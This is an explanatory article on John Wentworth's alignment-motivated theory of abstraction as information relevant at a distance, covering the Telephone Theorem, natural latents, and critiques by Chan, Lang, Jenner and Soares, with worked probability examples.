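# Wentworth's definition of abstraction as information relevant at a distance

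## What the definition says

In 2020, John Wentworth proposed defining an abstraction of a system as a summary that keeps only the information relevant to things far from the system. Under this definition, a simplified description can safely leave out everything else. The distance is usually in space, but it can also be in time or along a chain of causes. Wentworth works on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. His definition later became part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that many kinds of mind settle on the same summaries.

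The definition appears about halfway through *Abstraction 2020*, a series of about two dozen posts in which Wentworth was looking for a theory of abstraction that would suit "embedded agency". An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. The usual mathematical picture of a decision-maker instead separates the agent from its environment, as a player is separate from a video game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes what changes when the agent is part of its environment. The agent's model of the world has to fit within that world, and the agent has to reason about itself as a physical object made of parts that can change and can work against each other.

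Wentworth came to abstraction by considering the size of models. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), he pointed out that a map inside its territory is nearly always smaller than the territory, so it has to leave things out. A paper street map of New York can't show the position of every atom in the streets, but it must get some things right to be useful. Wentworth also claimed that the problems of embedded agency mostly reduce to problems of abstraction, though he said openly that this was an intuition he had not proved. In November 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on humanity's long-run prospects, gave him $30,000 for the project. In *Payout Date*, the fund's report on that round, Habryka (2019) gave as a main reason that alignment researchers had engaged seriously with Wentworth's posts.

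### A definition that any map passes

Wentworth opened the series in December 2019 with a different definition. *What is Abstraction?* starts from a low-level system and a set of "queries", statements about the system whose probabilities somebody wants to know. The abstract model keeps exactly the information relevant to the queries. For a box of gas, the low-level system is every molecule and the forces between them, and the queries are statements about pressure, volume and temperature. If the gas starts near equilibrium, its temperature, the number of particles and the volume of the box are enough to answer all the queries.

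This works for gases because physicists already know which questions to ask. It works much less well for another of Wentworth's examples, telling a friend "I am going to play tennis". The sentence changes the probability of many things, such as whether Wentworth will answer the phone in the next hour, and nobody can list them all in advance. The obvious solution, counting every statement whose probability changes on hearing the sentence as a query, would let any piece of information about a thing qualify as a perfect abstraction of it. Wentworth saw this problem and called the move "cheating".

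A comment under the post gives a good example of what the query-based definition allows. It calls a DNA sequence "ana" if MD5 (a standard function that scrambles any text into a number of fixed length) turns it into a prime number. Being ana is a real property that a laboratory could check. The commenter meant to show that an abstraction's worth depends on somebody's goals. Someone replied that this was true but mattered less than it seemed, because the plain four-letter sequence serves a huge range of goals and being ana serves almost none. That is surely right, but the query-based definition cannot express it, because each description answers its own queries perfectly. To rank one above the other, somebody has to choose the queries without looking at the answers.

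### Letting distance choose the queries

Wentworth's solution, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, was to let the queries be about everything far away.

When someone types "4+3" into Python, a programming language, and presses enter, voltages push currents through patches of metal and silicon. The person can think of this as adding two numbers because the exact voltages in the arithmetic part of the processor affect anything more than a few microns away, including the screen, the keyboard and the person, only through the numbers they encode. For example, 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts both count as a zero on such a chip.

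An astronomer predicting the path of the sun treats every other star as a point with a mass, because at such distances the arrangement of matter inside a star hardly matters. If the nearest star were two half-mass lumps a solar diameter apart, its pull on the sun would differ from that of a point by roughly one part in a million billion.

In the more polished write-up *Public Static* (June 2020), Wentworth explains that distance has this effect because many noisy variables sit between two far-apart things and carry whatever passes from one to the other. The noise wipes out fine detail, but some high-level signal gets through. Anyone who keeps that signal can answer every question about far-away things without testing each one against the low-level system.

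The processor fits this explanation well because a slightly high zero goes into one component and an ordinary zero comes out. The star fits it less well. The astronomer's equations include no noise between the star and the sun, and the effect of the lumps gets fainter until no instrument could detect it. The detail is lost for practical purposes, but a sufficiently exact calculation would still need it, which matters once the definition is written as an equation.

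### The condition

A *random variable* is a quantity whose value someone is unsure of, together with a probability for each value it might take. Tomorrow's rainfall and the complete state of a processor are both examples. In the equation, P(Y | X) means the probabilities someone should give to the values of Y after learning X.

Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if someone who knows the third can learn nothing more about either from the other. Two thermometers in the same room usually agree, so one reading helps predict the other. But if their errors are unrelated, someone who already knows the room's true temperature can't use the second reading to better predict the first.

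*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. For a coin that lands heads with probability x, MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, gives the uncertainty as

H(x) = x log(1/x) + (1 − x) log(1/(1 − x)),

with logarithms to base 2. It is 1 when x is one half, and it falls to 0 as the outcome becomes certain.

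Now take a world made of many variables and pick one of them, X_i, as the low-level system. Let N(i) be the set of variables that count as nearby, with X_i itself among them, and let X_far be everything outside N(i). A summary is a function f(X_i). Wentworth's condition is that

P(X_far | X_i) = P(X_far | f(X_i)).

Someone who has only the summary makes the same forecast about far-away things as someone who has the whole low-level system. Equivalently, X_i and X_far are conditionally independent given the summary, and the summary has as much mutual information with X_far as X_i does. (It can never have more, since it is computed from X_i.) The mutual information version is useful when the equation holds only approximately, as with the star, because the shortfall in bits measures how much information about X_far the summary has lost.

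Wentworth chose to leave the other nearby variables out of the equation. He considered a program that returns one of two values depending on a third, so that the first value is only sometimes relevant to the output. A cautious definition would keep anything that is relevant in some possible case. Wentworth preferred to average over the nearby variables, arguing that people do the same. Someone who asks whether the voltage in one wire matters to the screen does not know the exact voltages in the neighbouring wires, and is happy to assume their likely range.

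Averaging over unseen nearby variables can discard information that helps determine what happens far away. Let X be a fair bit and let there be a fair coin nearby. Suppose the only far-away variable is 1 when X and the coin differ and 0 when they match. Without seeing the coin, someone who knows X learns nothing about the far-away variable, so an empty summary satisfies the condition, even though X and the coin together determine that variable. If a second far-away variable records the coin toss, the summary has to keep X, because X_far covers all the far-away variables jointly and X now affects their joint distribution.

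The condition is easy to satisfy, because the full low-level system counts as a summary of itself, so the interesting object is the smallest summary that satisfies it. One can construct this summary by computing the forecast about X_far for each possible value of X_i and merging all values that give the same forecast. The result still satisfies the condition because merging these values doesn't change the forecast. No valid summary can merge more, because the condition requires any values merged together to have the same forecast. The smallest summary is therefore unique, up to a change of labels.

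The definition does not guarantee that the smallest summary will be small. In slides for a summit in May 2021, Wentworth presented it as an empirical claim that people can pick chunks of the world whose far-relevant summaries have few dimensions. He gave the example of a water bottle in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. The bottle contains an astronomical number of particles, but about six numbers give its position and orientation, plus a few more for the lid.

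The condition also does not guarantee that anyone can use the summary. A reader of *What is Abstraction?* asked whether you would still have an abstraction if you discarded the irrelevant information and encrypted the rest, using the solution to a very hard problem as the key. The encrypted summary does satisfy the equation. Wentworth replied that the posts mostly assumed unlimited computing power and that he expected a version of the theory with limited computation to exclude such summaries, but he did not supply that version.

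### An example with two bits

Suppose the low-level system X consists of two fair, independent bits, a and b. A nearby variable M holds an exact copy of b and a copy of a that is wrong with probability 0.1. A faraway variable Y equals M's copy of a.

Whatever b is, Y is 1 with probability 0.9 when a is 1 and with probability 0.1 when a is 0. The four possible values of X therefore yield two forecasts. The recipe merges those values into two groups, one for each value of a, so the smallest summary is f(X) = a.

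To someone who knows nothing, Y is a fair coin, with 1 bit of uncertainty. To someone who knows a, the remaining uncertainty is H(0.1), or 0.469 bits. The difference, 0.531 bits, is all the information X contains about Y, and a alone provides all of it. Noise in M has destroyed the rest. The bit b provides no information about Y because, although M holds a perfect copy of b, that copy does not reach Y. *The Telephone Theorem*, which Wentworth published in 2021, covers how much information survives a long chain of such noisy steps.

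Now move M into the far-away group and change nothing else.

| Summary of X | Bits about Y | Bits about M |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.531 | 1.531 |
| a only | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| b only | 0 | 1 |

Now, keeping only a loses a full bit of information. The smallest summary is the pair (a, b), so nothing can be discarded. The physical set-up is the same in both cases, and only the choice of which variables to call nearby has changed.

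This is somewhat worrying, because choosing the neighbourhood looks a lot like choosing the queries. If any neighbourhood is allowed, the earlier problem returns. For example, someone could build a machine that detects ana DNA and count everything in the world except its output as nearby. The smallest summary of a DNA molecule would then be whether it is ana.

The original post leaves the choice of neighbourhood N(i) to the application. It might be based on position in space or time, or on Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables M that separates an inside X from an outside Y, so that X and Y are independent given M. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth described "far away" in terms of many Markov blankets nested like the layers of an onion. This constrains the neighbourhood to follow causal structure, but it does not fix how many layers count as nearby. Filan observed that the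 layers might be packed tightly or loosely, and Wentworth agreed that they provide no measure of distance, only a sense of what it means to get further away.

The definition does not specify a direction. Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside, and asked what the right summary of the house would be. Wentworth answered that it depends on the direction in which one draws the blankets. He added that other versions of the theory don't use blankets and are based on which regions of the world share information with the house. If the summary depends on direction, the ana-detector is just one more direction, though an extremely narrow one. The definition still allows the silly result, but it improves on its predecessor because most of what lies far from a DNA molecule has no connection with ana-ness, so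 someone has to make a special effort to get that result.

If the condition holds with no other variables counted as nearby, the summary covers everything outside the system, so nobody has to decide where "nearby" ends. *Public Static* treats this as the special case found in mathematics and programming. A well-written function affects the rest of a program only through its inputs and outputs, so a programmer can ignore its internal variables everywhere outside the function.

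### Leaky abstractions

Physical systems rarely have boundaries like that. Programmers call an abstraction leaky when details that it should hide turn out to matter anyway, and a reader of *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* asked how the definition handles a case called row hammer. A computer's main memory stores bits as electric charges in rows of tiny cells. Mutlu and Kim explain in *RowHammer* that when a program repeatedly accesses one row, bits can flip in the physically adjacent rows. The abstraction leaks because the charges, which software should be able to ignore, change the bits it uses.

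We would expect some discarded details to affect nearby variables, because a summary can meet the condition by preserving only the information relevant to distant ones. Row hammer begins this way, with interference between adjacent rows of memory.

But the effect does not stay there, because a flipped bit in the next row is a digital value, and computers carry digital values intact over long distances. Mutlu and Kim call row hammer a prime example of a circuit-level fault that creates a practical and widespread security hole, and they note that the flips occur at consistently predictable locations, which helps an attacker. The summary "the bits stored in this row" therefore fails the condition, because it omits how often a program has accessed the row, which can change what happens far away.

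How badly it fails depends on the probabilities in the equation. In ordinary use, almost no program hammers a row, so the omitted number carries close to zero bits of information. Someone who hammers rows on purpose changes those probabilities, so the omitted number matters and the summary is no longer good enough.

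## Whole systems, interventions and long distances

The condition in the previous section covers only one low-level system at a time, but an engineer reasoning about a whole chip has to summarise many of its parts at once. *Public Static* applies the condition to every chunk of a system in parallel, which leads to a simpler way of writing down the whole system.

### Many chunks at once

Divide a system into chunks X_1, X_2 and so on that don't overlap. Each chunk has its own neighbourhood and its own summary f_i(X_i), or f_i for short. Now pick k chunks, no two of which are close together. Then

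P(X_1, …, X_k | f_1, …, f_k) = P(X_1 | f_1) × … × P(X_k | f_k).

Once someone knows all the summaries, the leftover detail in one chunk is no help in guessing the leftover detail in any other.

The derivation starts with X_1, which is far away from all the other chosen chunks. By the one-variable condition, X_1 is therefore independent of all of them together, given f_1. The other summaries are functions of those chunks, so they add no information about X_1. The same holds for every chunk. By the chain rule of probability, the left-hand side equals the probability of X_1 given all the summaries, times the probability of X_2 given X_1 and all the summaries, and so on. Each factor reduces to P(X_i | f_i), because everything else it is conditioned on comes from other chunks. Wentworth's proof also adds the chunks one by one, using a lemma that lets him replace any summary with the full chunk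 it summarizes.

Suppose an engineer picks ten well-separated chunks of circuitry, each with a thousand distinguishable voltages and a one-bit summary. A table of probabilities for every combination of voltages would have 10^30 entries. With the factorization, the engineer needs 1,024 probabilities for the combinations of bits, plus a thousand for each chunk's voltages given its bit, or about 11,000.

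The equation allows the summaries to be strongly related. For example, two distant wires that carry the same bit always have matching summaries. The equation only requires their exact voltages to vary independently around the values for that bit.

That requirement can fail on a real chip. If the power supply sags, voltages dip everywhere at once, and a low reading in one chunk helps predict a low reading on the far side of the chip. The zeros and ones are then not enough, and each summary also has to include whatever information its chunk carries about the supply. An engineer would probably prefer to add the supply voltage to the model as a separate variable.

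### Setting a variable instead of observing it

Someone who hammers a row of memory is choosing how often to access it, which is different from observing how often a program happens to do so. Researchers who study causation call such a choice an *intervention*, and write do(X = x) for setting X to the value x from outside. In the causal version of Wentworth's condition, any two values x and x′ with the same summary must have the same far-away effects:

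P(X_far | do(X_i = x)) = P(X_far | do(X_i = x′)).

A post on the forum LessWrong, *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, discusses an example about cholesterol and heart disease. Total cholesterol fails the condition if its two main forms, LDL and HDL, affect the heart differently, because the effect of raising the total then depends on which form goes up. The pair of LDL and HDL levels meets the condition because, in the example, the many arrangements of atoms that produce the same two levels all have the same effect on heart disease.

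Prediction and planning can need different summaries. Suppose air pressure is low on one day in five, storms follow 60% of low-pressure days and 5% of the others, and a barometer always reads correctly. The chance of a storm is then 60% when the barometer reads "low" and 5% when it reads "high", so a summary for predicting storms has to keep the reading. But if someone turns the needle by hand, the chance of a storm is 16% wherever it points, so a summary for planning can discard the reading.

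Planning can also need information that prediction does not. For example, a perfect thermostat runs the heater harder on cold days so that the room stays at 20 degrees. Looking at the heater doesn't help predict the room's temperature, since the temperature never changes. But overriding the thermostat will change the temperature, so a summary for planning has to keep the heater's output.

The definition also requires a choice of which interventions to count. Mathematics and programming normally count every possible one, but *Public Static* calls this too strong for much of the physical world. For example, nobody expects the equations of fluid flow to hold if someone pushes all the molecules in a small region into one corner of it. Wentworth's weaker option is to pick at random among the low-level states that fit the chosen summary value, or to use whatever distribution of states a real machine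 would produce.

A reader of *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth's review of a paper by Beckers and Halpern, gave a similar example. Temperature is a good summary of a room, even though it would mislead anyone who froze half the room and burned the other half so that the average energy stayed the same. The reader pointed to a follow-up paper that averages the errors over the interventions people are likely to make. Temperature then still counts as a good summary, but the quality of a summary depends on who is intervening, as it does with row hammer. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) introduced "projected abstractions", which extend earlier definitions to summaries that lose information.

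Wentworth's set-up also assumes that each high-level variable summarises its own separate chunk of the low-level system. Beckers and Halpern call such abstractions "constructive". They conjectured that, apart from minor technical conditions, every abstraction that supports all high-level interventions is constructive. Wentworth doubted this because molecules in a fluid move around, so the set of molecules that determines the density at one spot keeps changing. He later withdrew the example after finding that it doesn't meet Beckers and Halpern's definition, and offered another. In the new example, the low-level system contains a list of results in scrambled order and a record of the scrambling, and the high-level variables are the same results in their proper order. Each high-level variable depends on the record, so the low-level system can't be divided into a separate chunk for each variable.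 *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) also describes abstractions that violate the conjecture, so requiring separate chunks does seem to restrict which abstractions are allowed.

For a programming function, where no noise lies between the system and everything outside it, the predictive condition is almost useless. If a program is deterministic and its input is known, nothing about it is uncertain, so even an empty summary passes. What matters to a programmer is what a sorting function would return for every list that someone might give it. Two functions that return the same output for every list are interchangeable, however differently they work inside. This is the causal condition with the strictest choice of interventions, and it holds exactly for any user who looks only at the output. (Someone who times the functions can often tell them apart.)

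### The Telephone Theorem

In physical systems, noise usually lies between distant parts. In August 2021 Wentworth published *The Telephone Theorem*, a result about what information gets through that noise. He named it after the game in which people whisper a message down a line and it often changes along the way.

The theorem replaces the people in the line with a sequence of Markov blankets, M_0, M_1, M_2 and so on. Each encloses the one before, so information about M_0 can reach M_2 only through M_1. If someone measures a toaster's temperature from across the kitchen, the blankets are successive layers of air.

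In a comment on the post, a reader objected that starlight covers a huge distance in a single hop. Wentworth replied that the light passes through many layers of nearly empty space, and that this feels like one hop because each layer conserves the information almost perfectly.

The mutual information between M_0 and M_n cannot increase as n grows, because M_(n+1) gets information about M_0 only through M_n. It also cannot fall below zero. So if the mutual information is finite to begin with, it must level off, and steps far along the chain lose almost none of it.

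Now consider a step that loses nothing at all. Let f_n(M_n) be the forecast about M_0 that someone should make after seeing M_n, which is P(M_0 | M_n). Someone who sees both M_n and M_(n+1) should make the same forecast, because the later layer adds nothing to the earlier one. But since the step lost nothing, the earlier layer adds nothing to the later one either, so f_(n+1)(M_(n+1)) must also be the right forecast. Therefore

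f_n(M_n) = f_(n+1)(M_(n+1))

with probability 1. Wentworth calls this a *deterministic constraint*, and it carries all the information about M_0 that survives the step. The functions can differ from layer to layer. Air further from the toaster is predictably cooler, and anyone measuring it can correct for that. Only unpredictable disturbances, such as small air currents, destroy information.

The blankets can also be moments in time. For a sealed box of gas, each M_n can be a snapshot of every molecule. Collisions amplify tiny uncertainties until the early positions and velocities no longer help predict the later ones. The energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same, so these are what remains useful for prediction after a long time. Physicists describe a gas with these same quantities, up to a change of variables.

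Wentworth used pieces of string to show that the theorem doesn't require exact conservation. In his example, someone cuts two new strings to match the length of an original, throws the original away, then cuts two to match each of the new ones, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 strings. If each cut has a typical random error of 1 millimetre, a typical string is then off by about 3.2 millimetres, but the average length of all the strings is typically off by just under 1 millimetre. The error in the average stays below 1 millimetre however many rounds follow, because the cutting errors cancel out more in each successive round. The average therefore carries the signal, shifting by only about 0.02 millimetres between the tenth round and the eleventh, and by less each time after that. Wentworth suspected that every constraint that becomes exact only in the limit involves an average of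 this kind, but he didn't know.

The averages of two successive rounds are almost never exactly equal. "Deterministic in the limit" means that the mismatch shrinks, and the probability of an exact match can be zero at every step. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who published a long critique of Wentworth's work on abstraction in 2023, thought many readers would miss this, and noted that one of Wentworth's later summaries of the theorem described the quantities as exactly equal.

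### A fading bit and a lasting one

Suppose M_0 consists of two fair, independent bits. At each step the first bit flips with probability 0.1, and the second never changes. After n steps, the first bit differs from its original value with probability p = (1 − 0.8^n)/2, so it retains 1 − H(p) bits of information about that value, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin toss that lands heads with probability p.

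| Steps | Bits left about the flipping bit | Bits left about the conserved bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 1 |

This is the pattern that Wentworth had in mind when he wrote that information is either conserved or lost over long distances. But the 2020 condition, taken exactly, requires keeping the flipping bit. After ten steps, its copy is 1 with probability 0.554 if the original was 1, and with probability 0.446 if the original was 0. Because these probabilities differ, the smallest valid summary of M_0 has to keep both bits. The probabilities get closer with every step but are never equal at any finite distance. Dropping the flipping bit therefore requires choosing how much loss is acceptable, and neither the condition nor the theorem specifies that.

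### How much the theorem proves

A reader who replied under the post found the mathematics close to tautological, though they did not find the proof trivial. In an "uncharitable summary", as they called it, the forecast P(M_0 | M_n) keeps all the information in M_n about M_0, and this forecast eventually settles down because information can't keep being lost forever. This seems to describe the proof accurately. Wentworth's examples are more interesting because they involve familiar conserved quantities, such as energy and volume, but physicists found those without the theorem. The reader had no idea how to find the equivalents for systems in general.

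The same reader noticed that the theorem keeps M_0 fixed and concerns what later and later layers reveal about it, whereas an abstraction in Wentworth's sense has to summarise something nearby in a way that serves to predict many different things far away. Englberger and Dhami draw a similar distinction between grouping a variable's states by their shared effects and grouping them by how their causes affect them. In one of their examples, a campaign runs advertisements to influence a hundred voters. To study what the advertisements did, it can be enough to know the number of yes votes in each group of voters who respond alike, without knowing who cast them. But these counts may not be enough to predict what happens next, which may depend on who voted yes. The theorem's functions f_n likewise summarise distant layers by what they reveal about M_0. The amount of information is the same in both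 directions, so the theorem does limit how much a nearby system can reveal about a distant layer, but it does not identify which details of the nearby system can be discarded.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected to people concluding from the theorem that only a little information can survive. Wentworth had once cited it as showing that far-apart parts of a system interact only through a "relatively low-dimensional summary". But the theorem applies equally to chains that lose nothing. If a line of computers passes on a million-bit file without errors, the deterministic constraint carries all million bits. Wentworth conceded the point, saying that he had relied on intuitions from physics when he treated deterministic constraints as low-dimensional, and that this was "arguably not true in general at all".

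Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the theorem concerns infinite limits, while useful abstractions work at finite distances. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out that information before it reaches another galaxy, so a theory of what survives at infinite distance would omit it. Another reader had suggested under the original post that measuring how far each piece of information travels would make more sense. Wentworth agreed with Chan, Lang and Jenner on this point too and said that finite distances had become a major focus of his work. The later theory of natural latents, set out in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), is his main attempt to deal with approximation.

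Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, reviewed Wentworth's research in the same month as that critique. The only claim he called straightforwardly wrong was about markets, not abstraction. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, because markets will pass up certain gains. Soares replied that capable traders would find a way to share those gains, and reported that Wentworth seemed to change his mind when he saw the point.

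On abstraction, Soares concentrated on a claim by Wentworth related to the Telephone Theorem. It concerns infinitely many random variables and a process that repeatedly picks one and redraws its value at random, given the values of all the others. F denotes everything about the variables that this process never changes. Wentworth claimed that once someone knows F, any finite amount of information about the system becomes useless for predicting variables far enough along any list of them without repeats. Soares did not particularly doubt this, but he objected that it requires infinitely many variables, whereas Wentworth wanted to explain concepts such as "window", and there are only finitely many windows.

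Noisy copies of a single bit, each wrong with probability 0.1, illustrate the difficulty. With infinitely many copies, redrawing them one at a time never changes the majority value, so F includes the original bit. With a thousand copies, redrawing can overturn the majority, though it almost never will. Nothing is then strictly conserved and F is empty, even though the copies obviously share a bit.

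In the discussion under the review, Soares made the same complaint about the Telephone Theorem, writing that what it establishes in the infinite case is not the limit of anything sensible about finite cases. This is slightly too harsh, since a finite chain that starts with 1 bit of information can't have more than ten steps that each lose a tenth of a bit. But this bound is weak, because a loss that is small in bits can be a large share of the information that remains. The flipping bit loses only about 0.003 bits between its tenth and eleventh steps, which is more than a third of what was left.

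Soares also examined a theorem that Wentworth hoped would show that abstractions have a simple mathematical form. Soares pointed out that the theorem assumes a small summary of the data exists, which was what he wanted explained. Wentworth agreed that this was a "great big gap". In reply to the whole review, Wentworth said that he and Soares had talked when his own estimate of how widely his results applied was at its highest, and that he had definitely underestimated how hard it would be to extend them to finite approximations. He doubted that this fully explained why they saw the results so differently.

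## Whether different minds would form the same summaries

Wentworth wanted his mathematics to explain why people and machines would share a concept such as "window". In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (April 2021), he divided the hypothesis into three parts. *Abstractability* is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, learn and use approximately the same summaries.

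The 2020 definition helps most with abstractability, because it identifies the quantity that has to be small, which is the amount of information relevant at a distance. Wentworth pointed to the success of science as evidence that this amount is usually small. Billions of things, including the weather and the phase of the moon, could conceivably affect a sled's speed down a slope, yet an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets a consistent speed.

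The definition also gives some support to the idea that different minds would form the same summaries. The light, sound and heat that reach a distant observer depend on a gear only through its far-relevant summary, so the observer cannot recover more about the gear from these signals than the summary contains. Two observers with very different brains therefore have to work from the same limited information, such as the gear's speed and temperature, and neither can find out how one particular atom is vibrating.

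Minds that have the same information can still use it differently. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagined one mind that tracks a gear's rotation speed ω and its temperature T separately, and another that tracks only a combination of them, such as ω²T. There are infinitely many such combinations, and all are relevant at the same distance as ω and T. Wentworth hypothesises that minds settle on a discrete set of summaries and don't use the combinations, but the 2020 equation doesn't specify that set. In the AXRP interview, he said that abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world, and that it is a further, non-trivial claim that selection pressure will make a system's internal organisation match that structure.

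### Which variables describe the world

Wentworth's definitions all start from a world already divided into variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that a different division can give different summaries.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether two particles both sit about 10 centimetres to the left of a mark or both about 10 centimetres to the right. Each particle's position is then shifted by its own normally distributed random amount, typically about a centimetre. Either position is enough to tell how the coin landed, so the two positions share one bit. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. Only the centre of mass depends on the coin toss, and the two numbers are independent. They therefore share no information, even though together they contain the same information about the particles as the two positions.

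Wentworth replied that physical locality determines which variables to use. Influences pass through neighbouring regions of space and time, so the natural variables are the states of small patches. He saw no reason to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches, since an agent's senses don't mix them that way. Redescribing the inside of a single patch is harmless, because it doesn't change what the patch shares with other patches.

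Jenner was not convinced, noting that physicists often describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's offset from it. This seems reasonable, even though the centre of mass depends on every particle at once. Jenner added that a series of small rearrangements, each involving only neighbouring variables, can together mix distant variables. A physicist who joined the discussion said that researchers working on a similar problem in quantum mechanics also rely on spatial locality, which is about as fundamental a constraint as physics has.

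Locality seems a good answer for observers with bodies, because two people standing in different places get their information from different patches of the world and work out the centre of mass afterwards. It is a weaker answer for a machine trained on a table of numbers, since whoever prepared the table may have filled it with centres of mass. Locality also does not specify how large the patches should be.

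### Goals and senses

In 2024, Martín Soto suggested to Wentworth that natural abstractions depend on what the observer wants. He argued that people find pressure useful because they care about large-scale patterns, but someone who cared only about the exact position of one gas molecule might not. Wentworth answered that the molecules move chaotically, so pressure, temperature and volume still summarise everything an observer can use to predict where that molecule will be later. Soto countered that pressure gives no information about where the molecule is, so that observer would have no reason to track pressure.

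Soto has a point under the 2020 definition. If the observer already knows the shape of the container, the smallest summary for predicting that particular position contains no information. Wentworth conceded something similar for an observer who cares only about, say, the tenth digit of the position.

The two then agreed that an observer's senses limit which distinctions it can draw, and that natural abstractions summarise those distinctions. Observers with different senses could therefore form different abstractions. Wentworth thought this would matter less for intelligent observers, because general intelligence is useful for many goals. His example was a game in which players don't learn how to win until late. Until then, they do best to gather resources and information useful for almost any goal. He expected a mind suited to such games to learn many natural abstractions and to pick up others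 as needed.

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a post from later that year, makes the objection with a simpler game. A player moves a cursor around a six-by-six grid of randomly arranged black and white pixels and flips their colours. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. Another scores for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the four-by-four centre. If both have too little memory to treat each pixel separately, the first will presumably learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "centre". The players have the same world, senses and memory, and differ only in their goals. The post argues that if the hypothesis applies only to minds that are alike in all these ways, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

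Wentworth replied that he did not want most of those conditions. The minds have to interact with mostly the same environment, but their goals and selection pressures can differ, as long as these reward general-purpose abilities and the minds acquire them. He said that a failure of such minds to converge would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. Different senses only raise the level of ability needed to converge. For example, people cannot see infrared or radio waves, but they came to use concepts of both as their abilities grew. A mind could manage without natural abstractions by simulating everything in full detail, but it might need exponentially more computation or data.

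The pixel game is not a very good test of this claim. Its pixels start out random, so no part of the board carries information about any other part, and "top half" matters only because of the scoring rule. A reader of the post pointed out that the result changes if both players share one board, because each then needs the other's concepts to predict the other's moves.

Wentworth's reply makes the hypothesis hard to test on weaker minds. If two of them fail to share a concept, a defender can say that one wasn't general enough. Wentworth's one prediction about weaker minds is that they will use different subsets of the same discrete set of summaries. Finding minds that use a continuous range of summaries, like the combinations of ω and T, would count against him.

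### From distance to redundancy

Wentworth's 2022 *Abstractions as Redundant Information* tries a different starting point, treating a good abstraction as information that many separate parts of the world contain. Anyone can estimate a gear's speed from one small patch of its metal and then predict how the other patches move. Similarly, someone can learn from a few pencils that pencils have graphite cores, and apply that to pencils they have never seen.

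Wentworth made this precise by defining redundant information as whatever survives the redrawing process that Soares later criticised. A coin and an exact written record of how it landed preserve the result forever, because each can be restored from the other. If the record is sometimes wrong, the result is gradually lost, as with the flipping bit in the earlier example.

This approach deals with the problem that a summary could depend on the direction in which someone draws the Markov blankets. Wentworth argued that information that gets through a long sequence of blankets must also survive resampling, since the other blankets still hold it. The same redundant information therefore covers every direction. He wrote that abstractability was now "basically proven", but noted that he had not yet addressed the summary's size. He later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he had been a bit overexcited.

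Redundancy also fits some concepts badly. A reader of their critique gave the number three as an example. A rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor make three objects, but nobody can recover "three" by examining the rug.

### Natural latents and translation

Wentworth and Lorell turned redundancy into a theorem about translating between minds. A *latent* is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain what it observes, such as the bias of a coin. For two parts of the world, X_1 and X_2, a latent L is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

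- Mediation: X_1 and X_2 are independent given L.
- Redundancy: X_1 alone determines L, and so does X_2.

Both conditions can hold approximately. The mediation error is the number of bits the two parts still share once someone knows L, and the redundancy error is the uncertainty about L that remains after seeing only one part. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature nearly meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once someone knows it, the details of one chunk don't help predict those of a distant one.

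The central result is that a mediating latent determines every redundant latent. Suppose L mediates and R is redundant. Either X_1 or X_2 alone is enough to calculate R, and the two answers always agree. But X_1 and X_2 are independent given L, so the two answers are too. Independent answers can always agree only if neither varies, so L must fix the value of R. When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about R given L is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

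Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin that is equally likely to have any bias from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's median is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average, mostly from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, and the actual figure is about 0.04 bits.

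However, the median is not a natural latent, because it mediates badly. Even after we learn which side came up more often in the first batch, the two batches still share about 3 bits of information about the bias.

The translation theorem concerns two idealised reasoners, Alice and Bob, who may use different latents. They divide what they observe into X_1 and X_2 in the same way and give the same probability to every combination of values, and each one's latent mediates between the two parts. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

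If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any latent of Bob's that mediates between X_1 and X_2 determines it. Conversely, if every mediating latent Bob could use determines Alice's, then X_1 alone must determine hers, because X_1 trivially mediates between X_1 and X_2 and Bob could use it as his latent. The same argument applies to X_2, so Alice's latent is redundant.

This also shows that the theorem requires little of Bob. If he has memorised every detail of X_1, he counts as having Alice's concept, because somebody could calculate it from what he knows. The calculation might be too long to carry out, as with the encrypted summary that satisfied the 2020 definition. In 2023, Wentworth agreed with Chan, Lang and Jenner that his results up to then did not cover how minds encode their abstractions.

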